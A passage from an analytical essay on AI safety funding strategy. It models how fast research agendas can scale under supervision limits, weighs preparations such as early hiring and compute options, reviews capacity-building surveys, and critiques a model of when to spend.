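Without the extra money, the fifty people would have produced 3.0 units of research over the same period. Ten times the budget therefore buys only about 11% more research in three years if the agenda has not prepared, and 48% more if it has. Output falls in the first year in every case because established staff are teaching new staff.

With inside training, supervision is the limiting factor for all three years. Staff cost $62 million in the third year, less than a third of the budget. Recruiting from outside more than doubles the number of supervisors by the start of the second year, but the new supervisors immediately take on newcomers, so output that year is lower than with inside training. Outside recruiting still has only a small advantage at the end of the third year. A funder with a longer deadline would gain much more from it, since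 by that point the agenda has more than twice as many supervisors as with inside training.

Preparing early changes what limits the agenda's growth. Thirty supervisors can take on ninety newcomers in the first year, but seven managers who double their number in a year can look after only 98 people, so the agenda needs more managers than that to reach 157 people. By the third year, money is nearly the limit, because staff cost $167 million and a 20% rise in pay would use up the whole budget. Researchers also duplicate much of each other's work by then, so 4.2 times as many effective researchers produce only 2.06 times the output.

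Preparation raises the amount of money the agenda can use much more than it raises the value of each dollar. The funder spends about $138 million on staff over three years with inside training, and about $338 million with early preparation. In both cases, the extra research costs roughly ten times as much per unit as the old agenda's research. The true cost is lower because this estimate leaves out later research by people who join in the third year.

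Changing one assumption at a time moves the three-year totals a long way:

| Change | Inside training | Outside recruits | Early preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| λ of 0.75 instead of 0.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ramp-up time of six months instead of twelve | 4.0 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| No newcomers in the third year | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Ten times the old agenda's compute from the start | 4.4 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
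| Early recruits need a year to learn the agenda | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

If the early recruits have to spend a year learning the agenda, they fill training places instead of supervising, and nearly all the benefit of hiring them early disappears within the three years. The value of early hiring therefore depends on how well what people learned while waiting matches what the agenda turns out to need.

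In this calculation, buying compute helps as much as two years of preparation, and the agenda can buy it within months. But the compute row assumes that labour and compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and the true elasticity may be close to zero. The estimate also leaves out AI research agents, which could raise every total if a computer can score the agenda's work.

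### Preparations that suit several agendas

A funder who does not know which agenda will win can still prepare, but must keep paying until the evidence arrives. The sizes and prices below are illustrative.

| Preparation | Cost per year of waiting | What the funder keeps if the evidence never comes |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty experienced recruits with skills that several agendas share | $8 million | Their research, and more supervisors for the field |
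| Ten people on each of five agendas | $20 million | A spread of bets |
| An option to rent 500 GPUs for a year | $1 million | Nothing |
| Standing grant terms with five groups | A few weeks of grantmakers' time | Familiarity with the groups |
| Seven extra managers | $3 million | Better-run groups |

Interpretability, AI control and scalable oversight all need people who can train language models, design tests that are hard to game and notice when a result is a bug. Someone who has practised these skills on one agenda has less to learn on another. Across millions of papers and patents, Hill, Yin and colleagues found a "pivot penalty", meaning that the impact of new research falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work. Theory needs different people, so a funder who takes it seriously would need a separate reserve of mathematicians.

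Funders rarely pay for this kind of preparation. Myers, who wrote the NIH study of scientists' changes of direction, said in *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that he knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change their laboratories' focus. Funders almost always expect new knowledge and papers in return. The MATS Residency for experienced newcomers is one of the few schemes that come close to such a grant.

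Keeping a team of ten on each agenda maintains its methods and gives new staff something to build on if the agenda suddenly expands. Neddermeyer's small implosion group did this for Los Alamos when implosion work expanded in 1944. If the funder later concentrates on one of the five agendas, keeping the other four teams as a fallback costs $16 million a year.

**Options on compute.** An option is the right to buy something later at a price agreed now. At the earlier rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 500 GPUs cost about $11 million for a year, and a provider might sell an option on them for perhaps a tenth of that. If no provider will, a funder could rent the GPUs now and lend them to safety researchers until the chosen agenda needs them. That would cost about ten times as much as the option but would also produce some research.

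**Standing grant terms.** A funder can agree in advance with several groups how much each would receive if evidence came to favour its agenda, who would decide whether it had, and what the group must achieve before each further payment. Resolution's grant is already staged in this way, with about a third of the money held back. Agreeing terms early could save considerable time. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and fieldbuilding, estimates that a good project usually waits three to six months for a funding decision, which is 8% to 17% of a three-year deadline.

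Hiring grantmakers early helps in the same way. *Philanthropy needs ambitious projects immediately* quotes Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving as saying that a new AI grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money usually sits in an account for another year. He was recruiting at the time, so his estimate may be high, but even if a grantmaker costs $300,000 a year, that is only 1% of $30 million.

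Managers hired early learn how the researchers work while the group is still small enough for them to know everyone. If they wait too long for an expansion to run, the best of them will probably leave.

The five preparations together cost about $32 million a year, roughly 9% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. Funders already pay for many small live teams, so the new spending would be closer to $12 million.

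Let *h* be the chance that decisive evidence arrives in a given year, *V* the value of being ready when it does, and *c* the yearly cost of waiting. Preparation pays if:

h · V > c

The recruits and managers cost about $11 million a year. If *h* is 10%, hiring them early is worthwhile only if being ready is worth more than $110 million, or about $70 million if the recruits' research in the meantime is worth half their cost. In the three-year estimate, early preparation adds 1.1 years of the old agenda's output but also leads the funder to spend $200 million more on staff. Counting only research done within those three years, *V* is positive only if the funder would pay more than about $180 million for a year of the old agenda's output, which used to cost $20 million. A funder who thinks a new result has made the agenda ten times as valuable might pay that much.

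### Coefficient Giving's case for building capacity

A team of 11 at Coefficient Giving works to increase the number of able people preventing global catastrophes, now mostly from AI. It gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grants are large compared with the reserve described above. Manifund's *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025) lists $60 million for MATS, $25 million for BlueDot and $25 million for FAR.AI, each over two or three years.

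*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of the team, argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. The argument depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easily they can change a friend's career. The team member thinks careers are easier to influence than people assume, and that many recent recruits at organisations such as Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams would achieve more by founding or joining training organisations.

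The main evidence is a 2023 survey of 329 people, most of them either staff of AI companies and safety organisations or promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their career. About 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by the careers charity 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%. Only 2% named MATS, which was then very new.

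These numbers probably overstate the programmes' effect. The team found some of the respondents through the programmes, and people answering a funder's survey may think first of what that funder pays for. The survey also left out people who passed through the same groups and then did something else.

An earlier survey in 2020 has similar weaknesses, as Rose acknowledges in *Introduction & Takeaways*. It was by invitation, had at most 217 respondents and consisted mostly of success stories. Rose and his colleague Claire Zabel had thought that a few efforts might prove more than a hundred times as influential as the rest, but the survey found much smaller differences. This is mildly good news for a funder that wants to expand training quickly, because it doesn't have to find the one exceptional programme.

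Both surveys measure what brought people into the field, not what made them able to supervise. For example, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, got a grant for part-time safety research in 2022, joined MATS early in 2023 and then founded Apollo, which he says would not exist without MATS. He went from the grant to founding Apollo in about a year, but somebody had given him a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015, and he had taken degrees in machine learning to prepare.

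Capacity-building is meant to produce more supervisors, but it also takes up the time of existing ones. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, thinks active researchers should spend more of their time on it. Once an agenda is expanding, supervisors who run university workshops have less time for new hires. Capacity-building therefore takes the least supervision away from new hires in the years before the evidence arrives, when there are fewer of them.

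### Late returns and loyalty to an agenda

One reader of the capacity-building essay expected AI to advance so fast that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety next year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. Someone replied that newcomers will use the same AI systems to fill gaps in their own knowledge. In a separate discussion of whether capacity-building makes sense if advanced AI arrives soon, a commenter said that people, even some students, often do useful work within a year of getting involved. If so, training is still worthwhile on a fairly short deadline, but with little time to spare. By the earlier ramp-up figures, a newcomer takes almost 16 months to make up for the time the group spends training them, and a future supervisor takes much longer.

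Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which its publisher labels a rough research note, argues that if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, talent will be the limit and nobody could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in time. If that happens around 2035, funders have years to found organisations and train researchers, and AI labour might by then absorb money far more easily than human staff do. The note concludes that experienced people who can start work immediately should focus on the earlier scenario, while funders have more influence in the later one. Building a reserve of trained people is therefore useful mainly if full automation arrives between those dates.

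Some trained people will go on to work on making AI more powerful. In an analysis of MATS alumni, 1.4% were doing so, while 49% were employed in alignment or control and 29% were doing independent alignment research. A MATS staff member later gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs to one in capabilities. Even at that ratio, most of the benefit remains unless the one person in nine who works on capabilities does nearly as much harm as the other eight do good.

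Training people in one agenda also gives them a reason to defend it. Because of the pivot penalty, a researcher who leaves an agenda after five years can expect their next work to have less impact. Their reputation and their students' jobs also depend on the old agenda. The same people often review proposals and judge whether new results count against their approach. It could therefore be harder to concentrate resources in a field with five well-staffed agendas than in one with five small ones, because more people would dispute the evidence.

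A funder can reduce this by promising to support people if their agenda loses. A reader of the essay suggested a similar guarantee for people who try to found training organisations and fail. They would receive $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if they couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, or $6 million for a reserve of twenty, and most would probably find work long before the payments ran out.

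### When to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tried to calculate how fast funders should spend. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They imagined a single funder with $4 billion who each year divides spending between research and influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The stock of research *R* changes as follows:

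dR/dt = x^η · R^α − d · R

*x* is the year's spending on research. The exponent η (eta) plays the same role for spending as λ does for researchers, and α plays the same role as φ. The last term subtracts research that goes out of date, at about 3% a year. Their best guess for η was 0.3, so ten times the spending in a year produces only twice the new research. They set α to zero because they could not tell whether earlier work makes later work cheaper or more expensive.

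An S-shaped curve then converts research and influence into a chance that AGI goes well, and a computer searches for the spending schedule with the highest chance over all possible arrival dates. Under the best schedules, the funder spent between 5% and 35% of its capital a year, compared with at most 3% at the time. For a problem of medium difficulty, the best spending rate for the rest of the decade averaged about 30% a year if the median date for AGI was 2030, 12% if it was 2040 and 10% if it was 2050.

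The model also includes a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is close and spends what it can. Cook and Corlouer guessed that the alarm would come six months before AGI and that the funder could use only a tenth of its money. They lowered η to 0.05 for that period because few researchers would have the access they needed. At that value, ten times the spending yields just 12% more research. This is an extreme case of evidence arriving too late for an unprepared field to use. Even so, in their tests a fire alarm improved the funder's prospects by 36% and raised the best rate of spending beforehand.

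The economist Phil Trammell found an error in this part. Because η differs before and after the alarm, the comparison depends on the unit of money. Counting in thousands of dollars instead of millions multiplies the effect of early spending by about 8 but the effect of late spending by only 1.4. Trammell thought the mistakes were large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable. He also objected that the model assumes a single funder, while real donors respond to each other. Cook accepted that the fire alarm was "subtly problematic" and wrote that he had not recalculated it. He pointed out that the main results assume no spending after the alarm, but added that they are probably too high if there will be good opportunities then.

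The starting capital in Cook and Corlouer's estimate was wrong within weeks, because more than half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. Another simple model, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, gave a best rate of no more than 5% a year even if AGI comes soon, which is a seventh of Cook and Corlouer's upper figure.

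Cook and Corlouer also left out adjustment costs, so the funder in their model can multiply its spending overnight and get the same return as one that built up slowly. They considered making returns depend on past spending, but decided this would complicate the model too much. If returns did depend on past spending, the best schedule would probably start earlier and rise more gradually, and some of the early money would go to training people and hiring managers.
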